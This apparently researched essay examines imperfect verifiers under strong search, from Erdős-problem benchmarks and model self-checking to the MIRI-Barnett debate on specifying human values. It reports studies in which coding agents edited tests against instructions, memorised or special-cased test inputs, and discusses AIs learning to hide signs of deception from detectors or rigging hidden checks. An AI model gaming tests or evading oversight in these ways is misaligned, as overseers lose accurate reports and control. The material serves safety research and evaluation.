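The proportion of solved problems has risen quickly, however. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*, AI attempts on Erdős problems early in 2026 succeeded only 1% to 2% of the time, mostly on easier ones. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 difficult problems as solved. Many of the solutions came from an unreleased OpenAI model, whose results the company had published that month with *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The list includes solutions by anyone, with any budget, so it doesn't give a success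 rate. Terence Tao, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, made the same complaint about earlier reports, saying that successes are announced and failures are not.

Requiring a formal proof makes answers easier to check but harder to produce. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes another Erdős conjecture, about distances between points, that an OpenAI model had resolved in an 18-page argument. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep result that the original argument could cite. A model might therefore find a correct proof but score zero because it can't formalise the argument in Lean.

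A mathematician must still confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, which is not always straightforward (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which an AI system settled nine of 353 formal statements taken from Erdős problems. One of these problems used the word "density", which has several meanings. The system disproved the claim under one reading and proved it under another, while a third remains open.

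Such benchmarks also start after somebody has chosen what to prove. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work, discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much harder than proving them. Lean can check a lemma's proof, but it does not identify which lemma is worth proving.

### Do models check better than they solve?

When no program can check an answer, a language model might do it instead. This can help only if models check answers better than they solve problems, and several studies have tried to measure the difference.

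In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had three leading models of the time write solutions to 80 recent competition problems, most of which required proofs. Experts then spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in 200 of the solutions. They marked a step as wrong if it contained a mistake or relied on an earlier mistake. The models also marked their own solutions, and on all but a few problems, the share of steps they judged correctly was higher than the share they had written correctly. The researchers conclude that checking a solution tends to be easier than writing one.

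This comparison is biased in favour of checking. A model that marked every step correct would agree with the experts on exactly the correct steps, so its checking score would equal its solving score even if it checked nothing. If only 40% of the steps were correct, tossing a coin for each would give a checking score of 50%.

Balanced accuracy is a fairer measure. It is the average of the share of correct steps a model accepts and the share of wrong steps it rejects, so guessing scores 50%. GPT-5 scored 86.5%, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 70.6%, and GPT-4.1 scored 56.2%. The published figures for GPT-4.1 imply that it accepted about 98% of correct steps but rejected only 14% of wrong ones. The other weak models also accepted nearly every step.

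Some of the results still point to a gap between checking and solving. Only 4 of the 72 solutions that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote were entirely correct, yet when it judged whole solutions by all three models, its balanced accuracy was 78%, much better than chance. But the models' ranking as checkers roughly matched their ranking at solving difficult problems, and Pandit and colleagues suggest that checking may require a certain level of solving ability. If so, a model is least reliable at checking solutions to the problems that are furthest beyond its ability.

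Motwani and colleagues tested more directly whether a model's judgement can guide a search. They had a model write N stories and choose the best by comparing every pair. GPT-5.2 then compared the chosen stories with stories written in a single attempt. The chosen stories won more than half the time even when N was 2, which suggests that the model's judgement was better than chance. The advantage grew with N and was larger for a model with 8 billion parameters than for one with 4 billion. This assumes that GPT-5.2 is a good judge of fiction, though the human preferences for the trained model lend some support to that.

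Kim explains why a system's ability to find solutions does not guarantee that it can check them. Adding search to a verifier produces a solver, as in Levin's method, but there is no general way to turn a solver into a verifier. A solver needs to produce only one good answer and may not recognise others. Someone who has learnt one proof of Pythagoras's theorem can always produce a correct proof, but may be unable to judge a different one.

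Facts are a separate case, because a model that has forgotten a basketball score can't work it out. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight models invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, wording each fact ten different ways. The models learnt to judge whether a proposed cure was right before they could name the cure themselves, and the gap usually closed with more training. When the models then studied unrelated facts, their ability to name the cure collapsed, while their ability to recognise it declined more slowly.

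After training on sentences that updated a fact, the models gave the new answer when asked, but they accepted both the new and the old answer as correct. None of the sentences stated that the old answer was now wrong.

Davidson and colleagues found the same pattern in commercial models, using facts that vary in how much people have written about them. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. It accepted the right score in 80% of cases and rejected a wrong one in 88%, for a balanced accuracy of 84%. Guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 50%, so 84% is about two-thirds of the way from guessing to perfect accuracy.

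There was no gap between recall and checking at either end of the range. The models were good at both for recent closing values of the S&P 500 share index, which many sources repeat, and could do neither for old lottery numbers, which hardly anyone writes about. Giving the models more time to reason did not meaningfully improve their recall or their overall accuracy in checking.

Even a clear gap may not be enough to find an answer. Suppose GPT-5.4 judged 1,000 possible scores for one of those basketball games, with an 88% chance of rejecting each wrong score and a 20% chance of rejecting the right one. It would accept about 120 wrong scores.

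## What strong search does to a verifier with errors

GPT-5.4 would accept so many wrong basketball scores because they far outnumber the right one. A much more accurate verifier has the same problem when solutions are rarer.

### The share of accepted candidates that are real

Suppose a proposer has a base rate of b, and the verifier accepts a share a of the real solutions and a share f of the wrong candidates. The number f is the false-acceptance rate. Accepted solutions then make up a × b of all candidates, and false acceptances make up f × (1 − b). The share of real solutions among the accepted candidates is therefore

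ab / (ab + f(1 − b)).

If one plan in 10^10 is good, a verifier that accepts every good plan and one bad plan in a million will accept about 10,000 bad plans for each good one. It still classifies 99.9999% of plans correctly. A verifier that rejected every plan would be even more accurate, with only one error in 10^10 plans.

A commenter in the dispute between Steinhardt and Habryka made this point with other numbers. If there are 100 bad plans for each good one, the same verifier accepts 10,000 good plans for each bad one. If there are 10^50, it accepts 10^44 bad plans for each good one.

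Dividing the accepted solutions by the false acceptances gives the odds that an accepted candidate is real:

(b / (1 − b)) × (a / f).

The first factor is the odds before the check, so the check multiplies them by a/f. Since a is at most 1, one check supplies at most log2(1/f) bits of selection. A check with a false-acceptance rate of one in a million supplies at most 19.9 bits. Finding the good plan takes 33.2 bits, and the missing 13.3 correspond to the 10,000 bad plans that also pass. GPT-5.4's verdicts on basketball scores supply log2(0.8/0.12), or about 2.7 bits, while picking one score out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits.

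Generating more candidates does not change these odds, because false acceptances increase in the same proportion as correct ones. A better proposer improves the odds, and raising the base rate of good candidates tenfold helps as much as cutting the false-acceptance rate to a tenth. Wrongly rejecting solutions is a smaller problem if it happens at random, since a verifier that rejects half of the good plans loses only one bit.

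### Adding more checks

If a second check had the same error rate, and its errors were independent of the first's, one bad plan in 10^12 would pass both. Among the plans that passed, there would be 100 good ones for each bad one. The bits from independent checks add up, so these two together provide 39.9 bits.

But suppose that a tenth of the first check's false acceptances involve a flaw that no available check can detect. Then one bad plan in 10^7 will pass no matter how many checks there are, so the checks can provide at most 23.3 bits in total.

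| Number of checks | Bad plans accepted per good one, independent errors | The same, with a tenth of the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.00000001 | 1,000 |

Participants disagreed about which column is more realistic. One pointed out that a false-acceptance rate of 1 in 128 would imply a limit of 7 bits, but in practice people get many more by double-checking and combining sources of information. Another replied that these checks are not independent, and that complex problems probably need more and more kinds of check.

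Shared blind spots are easy to find, though nobody offered measurements. Ten buyers who inspect a refrigerator in the shop will all miss the shelf that cracks in its third year. A laboratory test that opens and closes the door 50,000 times might reveal the weakness, because it gathers information the buyers don't have.

### When the search finds the errors

The false-acceptance rate is an average over the candidates the proposer produces, so it is a poor predictor of how often the verifier will accept wrong candidates when an optimiser searches for ones that pass.

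The faulty divider that ignores remainders smaller than 5 accepts 25 of the 993 numbers between 1 and 1,001 that do not divide 1,001, so its false-acceptance rate for random guesses is 2.5%. For random 130-digit guesses at a factor of RSA-260, the rate would be roughly one in 10^129. Yet it accepts 2 as a divisor of every larger number, because dividing by 2 never leaves a remainder above 1. A search that starts with small numbers returns 2 at once, and a system trained on the divider's outputs could get a perfect score by answering 2 every time.

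Levin's search would also return 2, since few programs are shorter than one that prints a single digit. A strong optimiser's result depends on whether some false acceptance is easier to reach than any real solution.

Bad plans can be easier to reach because they have to meet fewer requirements. A participant in another alignment debate noted that good plans may be tightly constrained, while a subtle error in one step may leave the others free. If a good plan needs the one right choice out of ten at each of ten steps, only one of the 10^10 possible plans is good. If one particular mistake at the first step made the verifier accept anything that followed, 10^9 bad plans would pass.

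Scoring functions have a similar weakness. Suppose each plan's score is its real quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves centred on zero with the same spread. Plans that score 4 then have an average quality of 2. More search still finds better plans, but half of the apparent improvement is error. Occasional enormous errors make the problem worse. If one plan in a million scores 100 points too high, the top thousand of a billion plans will consist almost entirely of these overrated plans, and on average they will be no better than plans picked at random. Alignment researchers call such failures examples of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people aim for it.

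### Programs that pass the tests but fail the task

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied repeated attempts with an imperfect verifier. They had language models write at least 200 programs for each task in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and used its original tests as the verifier. They then ran the accepted programs on a much larger set of tests to find the false acceptances. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A program that wrongly turned fractions into whole numbers passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

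Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the tests, as the formula predicts for a lower base rate. For many of these models, the programs that passed were right less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o. No number of attempts could bring them up to GPT-4o's level, because the tests could not separate the wrong programs that passed from the right ones.

Stroebl and colleagues also gave each correct program 1 point and subtracted a penalty for each false acceptance. With a penalty of 4, an accepted program is worth using only if its chance of being right is above 4/5. At that penalty, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared, even if computing cost nothing.

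Further attempts hurt because the easy tasks soon have an accepted program, and most of those left are hard. Suppose f is 1%. Then 99% of accepted programs are correct on a task that a model gets right half the time, but only a third are correct on a task that it gets right once in 200 attempts. The effect was much weaker for some models, and a subset of tasks with poor tests accounted for much of the difference between strong and weak models.

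The models in that experiment wrote each program without seeing how earlier ones had fared. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs. These agents used visible tests to improve their work. The 30 tasks ranged from a data-format reader of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests checked each feature separately, and hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the written specification required. For a database, the visible tests tried each command separately, and the hidden ones combined several commands in one query.

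The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often failed many hidden ones. Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on hidden tests than on visible ones, depending on the search method. The gap tended to be larger for longer programs. Its 90th percentile grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in length, though length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

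More search did not close the gap, and in several setups the worst gaps grew. This makes sense because once nearly every candidate passes the visible tests, the results give almost no further information about which programs are good.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing the intended task. One agent's "compiler" did this by memorising the test inputs. But in other cases the features worked separately and failed together, which may be an ordinary mistake. *Countdown-Code* (2026) cautions that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not by itself evidence of reward hacking. The gap is therefore a better measure of false acceptances than of attempts to exploit the tests.

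Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided this ambiguity by making real solutions impossible. They changed the tests in two programming benchmarks to contradict the written task, and told the models to follow the task and report any conflict. The base rate was therefore zero, and every pass was a false acceptance. On tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, GPT-5 passed 76% when one expected result was wrong and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of short, self-contained problems with one wrong expected result. Some models edited the tests despite instructions not to, and some wrote programs that recognised the tests and handled them as special cases.

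These rates come from impossible tests, which a model can pass only by exploiting them, so they do not show how often models exploit tests when an honest solution is available. The rates also depend heavily on the instructions. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's rate was 92% with a loosely worded prompt and 1% with the strictest one. On SWE-bench, letting GPT-5 stop and ask for human help reduced its rate from 54% to 9%, but the same option made much less difference for Claude Opus 4.1.

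Zhong and colleagues also tried language models as a second check on the accepted programs. The models caught 86% to 89% of the exploits on short problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. By the formula, such a check supplies at most about 3 bits on the short problems and between 0.8 and 1.5 bits on SWE-bench.

### Tests that reject correct programs

A verifier can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of a widely used benchmark of 500 tasks that engineers had screened for faulty tests in 2024. The auditors examined the 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

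They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

| Fault | Share of audited tasks |
|---|---|
| The tests demand particular details of implementation | 35.5% |
| The tests check for features that the task does not mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

In one task, for example, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", but the description did not include that name. A correct fix that used a different name would fail.

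The share of faulty tasks is probably much lower among the other 362, since the auditors deliberately chose tasks that a strong model kept failing. But the 82 faulty tasks alone make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If no one could pass any of them, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The best score when OpenAI published the audit was 80.9%, so most of the remaining 19.1 percentage points would have been unattainable.

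These wrong rejections do more harm than the loss of a bit or so, because they are less likely to affect a solver who remembers the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible, and while solving one of them it recalled a detail from the software's release notes that the task did not mention. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the benchmark's problems or solutions. A model could therefore score higher by remembering more of the answers, even if it is no better at programming.

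OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, instead. According to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*, the company later found serious faults, including overly strict tests, in about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks too.

### Training an AI on one's own verdicts

People could correct the faulty tests in the SWE-bench audit because they could recognise a correct program that failed them. A verifier is harder to correct when the people who must correct it share its errors.

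An Alignment Forum comment, which other participants attribute to Eliezer Yudkowsky, makes this argument about training AI to do alignment research. It grants that someone who can verify solutions can, to some extent, train a system to produce them, but argues that without some clever trick, training would produce an AI that is "seeking out the flaws in our own verifier and exploiting those".

The comment imagines a foundation that expects human-level AI around 2050 and holds an essay contest to find out what it is getting wrong. Its judges keep giving the prize to essays that say AI is even less dangerous than the foundation thinks. An AI trained on these judges' approval would learn to reassure them. Hiring more judges with the same outlook would not help, because they would make the same mistakes.

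The argument is convincing when the judges' errors are systematic and easy to exploit, but it does not show that errors are always easier to find than good work. Training on people's comparisons produced both a real backflip and a robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. According to the comment, flawed alignment research may be much harder to recognise than a flawed backflip.

The post's author agreed that simply training an AI on people's approval would fail, and proposed starting with an AI that faithfully imitates a capable person's work over a few months. That AI would build a slightly more capable successor, which would build the next, so each would have to check only a small change. The plan assumes that the first AI is not already pretending to share people's goals, and critics doubted that anyone could be sure of this. If people detect signs of deception and train against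 them, the AI may learn only to hide the signs.

One participant suggested using the detector to choose between training methods instead of training against it. Suppose half of the methods produce honest systems, and the detector flags 90% of dishonest systems and no honest ones. Keeping only the unflagged systems raises the honest share from 50% to 91%. Training every system until the detector no longer flags it might leave the share at 50%.

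The participant added that if developers tried methods at random and rejected those that failed, Goodhart's law would not apply. A random search does not seek out the detector's errors, but the detector still supplies at most log2(10), or about 3.3, bits. If only one method in 100 produced honest systems, about 9% of the unflagged systems would be honest. Another participant compared repeated selection to evolution, which can also find the detector's errors, though perhaps more slowly than direct training.

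### Holding back part of the specification

A post on LessWrong applies the same idea to plans. It proposes describing a goal in more ways than necessary, including what the result should be like, what kind of plan should lead to it and what should follow from it. The AI plans using only some of these descriptions, and the others serve as a hidden check. For example, someone might ask for a hot cup of coffee within five minutes and hold back the requirement that making it not be too noisy. A plan that fails the hidden check suggests that the stated goal has a loophole.

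The hidden tests in *SpecBench* worked this way, and they revealed failures that the visible tests had missed. But when Zhong and colleagues hid all the tests on SWE-bench, models solved fewer of the original tasks, though they also almost stopped passing impossible ones. Letting models read the tests but not change them restored performance on the original tasks, but some models still wrote programs that recognised the tests.

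A hidden check is informative only if the plan was not selected for passing it. Suppose a bad plan has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing. If people keep rewording the goal after each failure without removing the flaw, they have an even chance of accepting a bad plan within about 700 tries. The post's author warns against this kind of reuse. The hidden requirements must also cover the flaw, and people cannot hold back a requirement they have not thought of.

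The scheme also has a weakness if the AI knows about the check, because a capable planner would treat it as another obstacle to overcome. The author therefore suggests giving the AI a conditional goal, which is to pursue the stated goal if it is correctly specified and otherwise shut down. To find out which applies, the AI works out what plan it would make if there were no check, and tests that plan against the hidden requirements. The designers would also make the AI prefer shutting down, so that if it rigged the test, it would do so in favour of shutting down.

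This assumes that the AI can simulate a planner that has no information about the check. The author thinks the assumption is reasonable because game-playing programs already simulate their opponents, but admits that building the conditional goal into an advanced AI could be very difficult.

A critic objected that the AI might still try to influence the test. To be useful, the AI must prefer some plans to others, so it cannot be indifferent between shutting down and each of them. The author replied that the AI would be like a patient who does not tamper with a medical test, because the right treatment depends on the true result. That answers the objection if the AI really has the conditional goal, but giving an AI the intended goal is the problem the scheme was supposed to make easier.

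Another commenter objected that hidden requirements could exclude good but unexpected solutions. That would repeat the mistake of the tests that required a particular function name. The author agreed that the hidden part should contain only what people want, not what they expect a solution to look like.

### Repairing the verifier

People can also correct the verifier each time they discover a false acceptance. Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this in *SWE-Marathon* while building a benchmark of 20 long programming tasks. They cite earlier work that found exploitable verifiers in more than 15% of the tasks in five similar benchmarks. For each new task, they ran a few trial attempts and had a separate AI agent look for ways to pass without doing the work. If it found one, they revised the task and tested it again. On some tasks, they also had an AI agent try out the finished program as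 a user would, and the final score was the lower of the agent's rating and the score from the ordinary tests.

After these repairs, 13 combinations of agent and model made 1,300 attempts in all. The researchers reviewed the records with help from a language model and found behaviour aimed at exploiting the tests or their surroundings in 13.8% of attempts. This figure shows that the agents kept looking for flaws after the repairs, but it does not measure how many flaws remained, because it includes attempts that the checks caught.

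Repairing a verifier is enough only if someone can recognise its false acceptances afterwards and they do little lasting harm. Both conditions hold for a benchmark, where researchers can read the records and run the task again. In the alignment debate, one participant proposed improving the tools for detecting deception whenever an AI learnt to evade them. Another asked how developers would know whether they had removed the deception or only its visible signs. The first suggested training against one detector and checking the effects with another, which again requires that the two do not share blind spots.

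What people repair also matters. One commenter on the LessWrong post cited Richard Feynman's 1986 account of the Space Shuttle's software. An independent group tested the finished software as if it were the customer, and treated any error as a serious failure whose origin had to be found, rather than just correcting the faulty line.

Suppose someone uses the faulty divider to look for a divisor of 1,003, which is 17 × 59, by trying 2, 3, 4 and so on, and bans each false divisor as they find it. The divider will accept 11 wrong answers before the search reaches 17, and factoring another number may require a new list of bans. Correcting the divider removes every false acceptance at once, but only someone who knows that a divisor must leave no remainder can correct it.

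## Whether a system that judges outcomes well specifies human values

Nobody has a rule for good outcomes in general that fits into one sentence, as the rule for divisors does. For years, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) treated this as one reason to expect powerful AI to go wrong. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that this reason had become weaker because the language model GPT-4 could already judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, all of MIRI, replied that he had misunderstood their concern.

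### The burning building and the cauldron

The dispute is partly about how to read two stories. The first, from Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, features an Outcome Pump, an imaginary device that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. In effect, the pump is a verifier attached to an effortless search. A burglar could specify "the lock is open", spin the ten dials of a combination lock once and find it open. The pump can also favour some outcomes over others. If it resets time after 99% of heads and 1% of tails, a fair coin will land tails 99 times out of 100.

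The pump's owner uses a wheelchair and cannot rescue his mother from a burning building. The pump cannot take instructions in English, so he identifies her with a photograph and sets the pump so that a reset becomes less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. He had not excluded explosions because he would never have considered using one to get her out. If he excludes them and tries again, she may fall from a window and break her neck.

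The outcome depends on how strongly the pump selects futures as well as on the measure it uses. Suppose the pump rejects every future in which she stays inside, a firefighter carries her out in one future in 1,000, and the gas main explodes in one in a million.

| Preference for distance | Rescues kept | Explosions kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1 in 2 | all | 500 rescues for each explosion |
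| Strong | 1 in a million | all | 1,000 explosions for each rescue |

Both rows use the same faulty measure, but only the strong preference makes it deadly.

Yudkowsky lists some of what the son left out. The son wants his mother healthy as well as alive, and not terrified by the rescue. He would accept the death of the family dog but would rather avoid it. Describing all his judgements would take a large but finite amount of information, and Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

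The second story comes from a 2017 talk by Soares. In the film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI. He noted that the broom's objective leaves out other things Mickey cares about, such as a dry floor. The goal of a full cauldron also gives a powerful planner no reason to stop. A planner that is 99.9% certain the cauldron is full can still raise that figure by adding more water or by preventing anyone from emptying the cauldron.

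### Barnett's argument

Barnett distinguishes between understanding human values, providing a usable function that scores outcomes by those values, and caring about them. A system that can predict what people would approve of understands their values, but it might lie about them or refuse to answer. It provides a usable function only if people can describe an outcome to it and rely on the score it returns. It cares about the values if it aims for high-scoring outcomes in its own choices. A con artist understands what his victims want, but they cannot rely on his advice. An honest adviser with no interest in a client's welfare would provide the function without caring.

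His argument then has three steps:

1. MIRI's researchers said that it would be hard to specify a function that ranks outcomes as people do, and that getting an AI to pursue it would be a further difficulty.
2. People can ask GPT-4 which outcomes are good, and it answers openly and nearly as well as an ordinary person, at least for outcomes described in text.
3. Specifying the function is therefore easier than MIRI's researchers had portrayed it, and they should expect alignment to be somewhat easier too.

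For the first step, he quotes a page from Arbital, an explanatory website. The page states the need for a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns its true value. It says this would probably solve "the whole problem", since a superintelligence would be good at working out the facts. He also quotes a 2016 paper in which Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task".

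The second step relies on people's experience of using GPT-4, which gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what people meant even when that differed from what they literally said. Barnett cited no measurements, but he offered to bet that models would soon tell good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as people do. He guessed that MIRI's researchers had expected AI to master language only just before it reached general human ability, too late for its understanding to be useful. Bensinger had already said that he and Yudkowsky had not expected GPT-4's command of language so early.

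Barnett claimed that there was now nearly an adequate function to put into a machine. Someone could then, hypothetically, connect it to a general-purpose maximiser. Steinhardt proposed the same thing for plans, but here the goal is good outcomes in general. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values or that alignment is solved.

### Knowing what is good and aiming for it

Yudkowsky replied that he had not thought at any time since 1996 that a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people approve of. He said the complexity of human values matters because it determines how much somebody has to get into the AI's preferences, and that a single bit might get there by luck but a whole morality will not. He compared better predictions to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine might well need bearings, but smoother ones are no reason to expect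 that someone will build it.

MIRI's 2017 research agenda, which Barnett also quotes, uses contraception as an example of how understanding what a process "intended" does not make people want it. People know that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, and they still use contraceptives.

Barnett protested that he had agreed with all this in the post. He had denied ever saying that MIRI expected AI to lack understanding, and his claim was about the function. Another participant tried to state the remaining disagreement in bits. If human values take very many bits to describe, they are a small target that training is unlikely to hit by chance. But once GPT-4 exists, the short instruction "ask GPT what's good" specifies roughly the same target. Barnett called this a reasonably accurate summary of his position.

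A critic answered that "dial a random number and ask whoever picks up" is just as short, and nobody regards being able to do that as progress on alignment. This is a good reply to the argument from length, because if a judge with ordinary human judgement were a specification of human values, people would always have had one.

Other participants objected that a stranger on the telephone would be slow and know little about the decision, whereas an AI could share everything it knew with a built-in language model. The difference in speed matters a great deal for search, because people would take far too long to judge as many plans as Habryka had in mind. GPT-4 therefore made it practical for an optimiser to consult an existing kind of judge constantly, but did not make that judge any better than a person.

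Another participant pointed out that even a short description of what people value may not help, because descriptions of bad goals get shorter too. Suppose an AI's knowledge of the world lets it specify "do what people value" in 30 bits and "do whatever earns reward" in 10. If training favours short goals by a factor of two per bit, as Levin's search favours short programs, the second goal is 2^20, or about a million, times as likely. A more knowledgeable AI might need only 25 bits and 5 bits, but the ratio would be the same. These numbers are invented, and nobody in the discussion knew the real ones. The participant thought it unclear whether training would favour a harmless goal, such as pure prediction, or a harmful one.

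Commenters also questioned the use of the word "care". One asked what evidence could show that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and does not have them. Another, who largely agreed with Yudkowsky, was willing to say that current models do care, but thought the problem had always been to make powerful AI care robustly, so that its concern for people survives unfamiliar situations and a great deal of optimisation. This commenter would be more optimistic if developers could make language models that users cannot trick into breaking the models' rules, without filtering inputs or outputs.

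### Right in ordinary cases or right everywhere

Soares argued that the hard part of specifying values is singling out something that stays good when a powerful AI optimises for it. An AI may know that it should call an ambulance if Alice is in labour and the car has a flat tyre, even if this problem is unsolved. He recalled predicting, around 2021 or 2022, that language models would answer ethical questions as easily as others, so GPT-4's answers did not surprise him.

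The two sides therefore need to settle whether a function counts as a specification if it judges ordinary cases correctly, or only if it correctly judges every outcome an optimiser using it would reach.

Whether a judge of outcomes is an adequate specification can depend on how powerful the optimiser is. Suppose a person is most comfortable at 21°C, and a judge has learnt from rooms between 10°C and 20°C that warmer is better. It ranks any two of those rooms correctly, so more tests in that range would not reveal a problem. If the judge controls a heater that cannot go above 20°C, it will choose 20°C, which is the best temperature available. But if the heater has no limit, the judge will keep raising the temperature past 21°C to lethal levels.

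If being right in ordinary cases is enough, GPT-4 came close to specifying ordinary moral judgement, and Barnett's conclusion holds for anyone who had said this would be hard. GPT-4 would also have been a far better guide for the Outcome Pump than distance, since it would surely have rejected both the explosion and the broken neck if given a fair description of them.

If the function has to be right everywhere, sensible answers to ordinary questions are only weak evidence that it is. The pump would select whichever future GPT-4 rated highest, which might be one where the mother looks unhurt to the scanner but is bleeding internally. The function on Arbital takes a complete description of the universe, while GPT-4 takes a text or picture that leaves almost everything out. An optimiser can exploit what the description omits as well as errors in the judgement. If so, the problem is not nearly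 solved, but there has been progress, since a judge with common sense excludes an enormous number of bad outcomes that a cruder measure would allow.

Barnett calls the higher standard unreasonable and says that it does not match what MIRI's researchers wrote. He points out that the story of the burning building is about the judgements "you would make", which an ordinary brain already contains. He also cites Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which asks only for an AI that is not almost certain to kill everybody, and claims that even this is too much to expect from current techniques. It explicitly does not ask for an AI with exactly human values, or for certainty that the AI will not kill everybody.

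The passage in *AGI Ruin* lowers the standard for the result but does not weaken the search. A judge can fail even this low standard if it would wrongly accept a catastrophe that the AI could bring about. The passage about the burning building helps Barnett more, because it places the standard in an ordinary person's head. But it covers that person's judgement of every possible path through time, and according to the same essay, a powerful enough genie would find paths that no human would think of. The documents are ambiguous, so both sides can quote them.

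In a note added to the story in May 2024, Yudkowsky wrote that he never meant to suggest that a superintelligence could not understand human values, and that the example is not literally about AI. One reader found it implausible to deny that the story is a parable about AI, but it can be one without being a prediction about what AI will fail to understand.

Bensinger, who had worked on MIRI's articles about the cauldron, said the example was about a gap in theory: nobody could formally describe a powerful optimiser that would fill a bucket and then stop, with no serious side effects, even though the task sounds easy. He said MIRI would have used the example even if robots had been filling buckets safely at the time. Another participant replied that MIRI had also claimed nobody knew how to get a general AI to do simple chores safely, and said GPT-4 was roughly such an AI.

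By Bensinger's explanation, GPT-4's good behaviour does not refute the theoretical claim, because the formal description is still missing. The cauldron story also gives little guidance about systems that do not search hard for the highest score, since an AI can fill a cauldron sensibly without anyone knowing how to make a relentless maximiser do so.

### Two meanings of "human values"

One commenter thought that people were talking past each other because they meant different things by "human values". Barnett and most commenters meant what people say when asked what they value and what they would do in various situations. MIRI's researchers meant something closer to what Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer.

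The commenter said that anyone could learn about values of the first kind by asking GPT-4, or a random person. Working out the second kind would require new moral ideas and arguments, which might be as hard to produce as new science. The commenter was not sure that the second meaning was coherent.

People's present judgements can differ greatly from what they would want after further reflection. A model that perfectly predicted ordinary opinion in many countries in 1700 would have rated slavery as acceptable. It would have been badly wrong about what those people would have wanted after another three centuries of learning and argument, and an optimiser that followed it might have prevented them from ever changing their minds.

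Soares thought that answers to moral dilemmas reveal very little of what makes a person capable of building a good future, and that much of it lies in how people reflect and resolve their inner conflicts. He therefore did not think ordinary people could directly name what an AI should optimise for, but he thought sufficiently careful people could specify it indirectly, by referring the AI to what people would endorse on reflection.

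Barnett asked why GPT-4's successors could not give the same indirect answer. Soares replied that the result depends on whose reflection the AI follows. If it follows a language model's imitation of a careful person, small flaws in the imitation's reasoning could grow into large differences in what it finally recommends. At Barnett's request, Soares also predicted that a model trained on nothing later than 1990, if asked what superintelligent machines should do, would not think of referring them to human reflection. He considered this prediction only loosely relevant.

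Barnett accepted that an AI with complete control of the future might need values of the second kind. But he pointed out that Yudkowsky had advised against building such an AI first, preferring a limited one that carries out a particular task. Yudkowsky had written that this might reduce the difficulty from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". Barnett took this to mean that MIRI had expected even the limited kind of specification to be hard. GPT-4 could grasp what a user meant and notice ambiguous requests, which he considered substantial progress on the limited kind.

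This is his most persuasive answer, because a limited task reduces the range of outcomes the function has to evaluate correctly. The size of the reduction depends on the task. Booking a flight leads only to familiar outcomes, but the tasks that MIRI's researchers had in mind were large enough to change humanity's position in the world, and plans for those could lead to almost any outcome.

Soares also favoured giving the first powerful AI a limited task, and he thought it foolish to try to give it human values at all. He roughly estimated that at least 80% of the problem was getting an AI to pursue any goal its designers chose, even one as simple as producing diamonds. On that estimate, a system that judged outcomes perfectly would still leave most of the problem unsolved.

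### How much a small error matters

Barnett's case is much stronger if a judge only has to be roughly right. But Yudkowsky argues elsewhere that value is fragile. He imagines an exact, 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness, and claims that the value an AI creates "falls off rapidly" if someone begins to alter the definition. For example, if the definition leaves out boredom, an AI might replay a single excellent experience for ever.

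In *An even deeper atheism*, Joe Carlsmith (2024) looks for a general argument behind such examples. In the best one he has found, a slightly wrong function mostly agrees with the right one within a limited set of outcomes, but not in the much larger set that a powerful optimiser searches. The outcome that the wrong function ranks highest is then no better, on average, than one picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter is worth almost nothing. Carlsmith does not consider this argument airtight, and says it needs a much fuller account of when and why the agreement breaks down.

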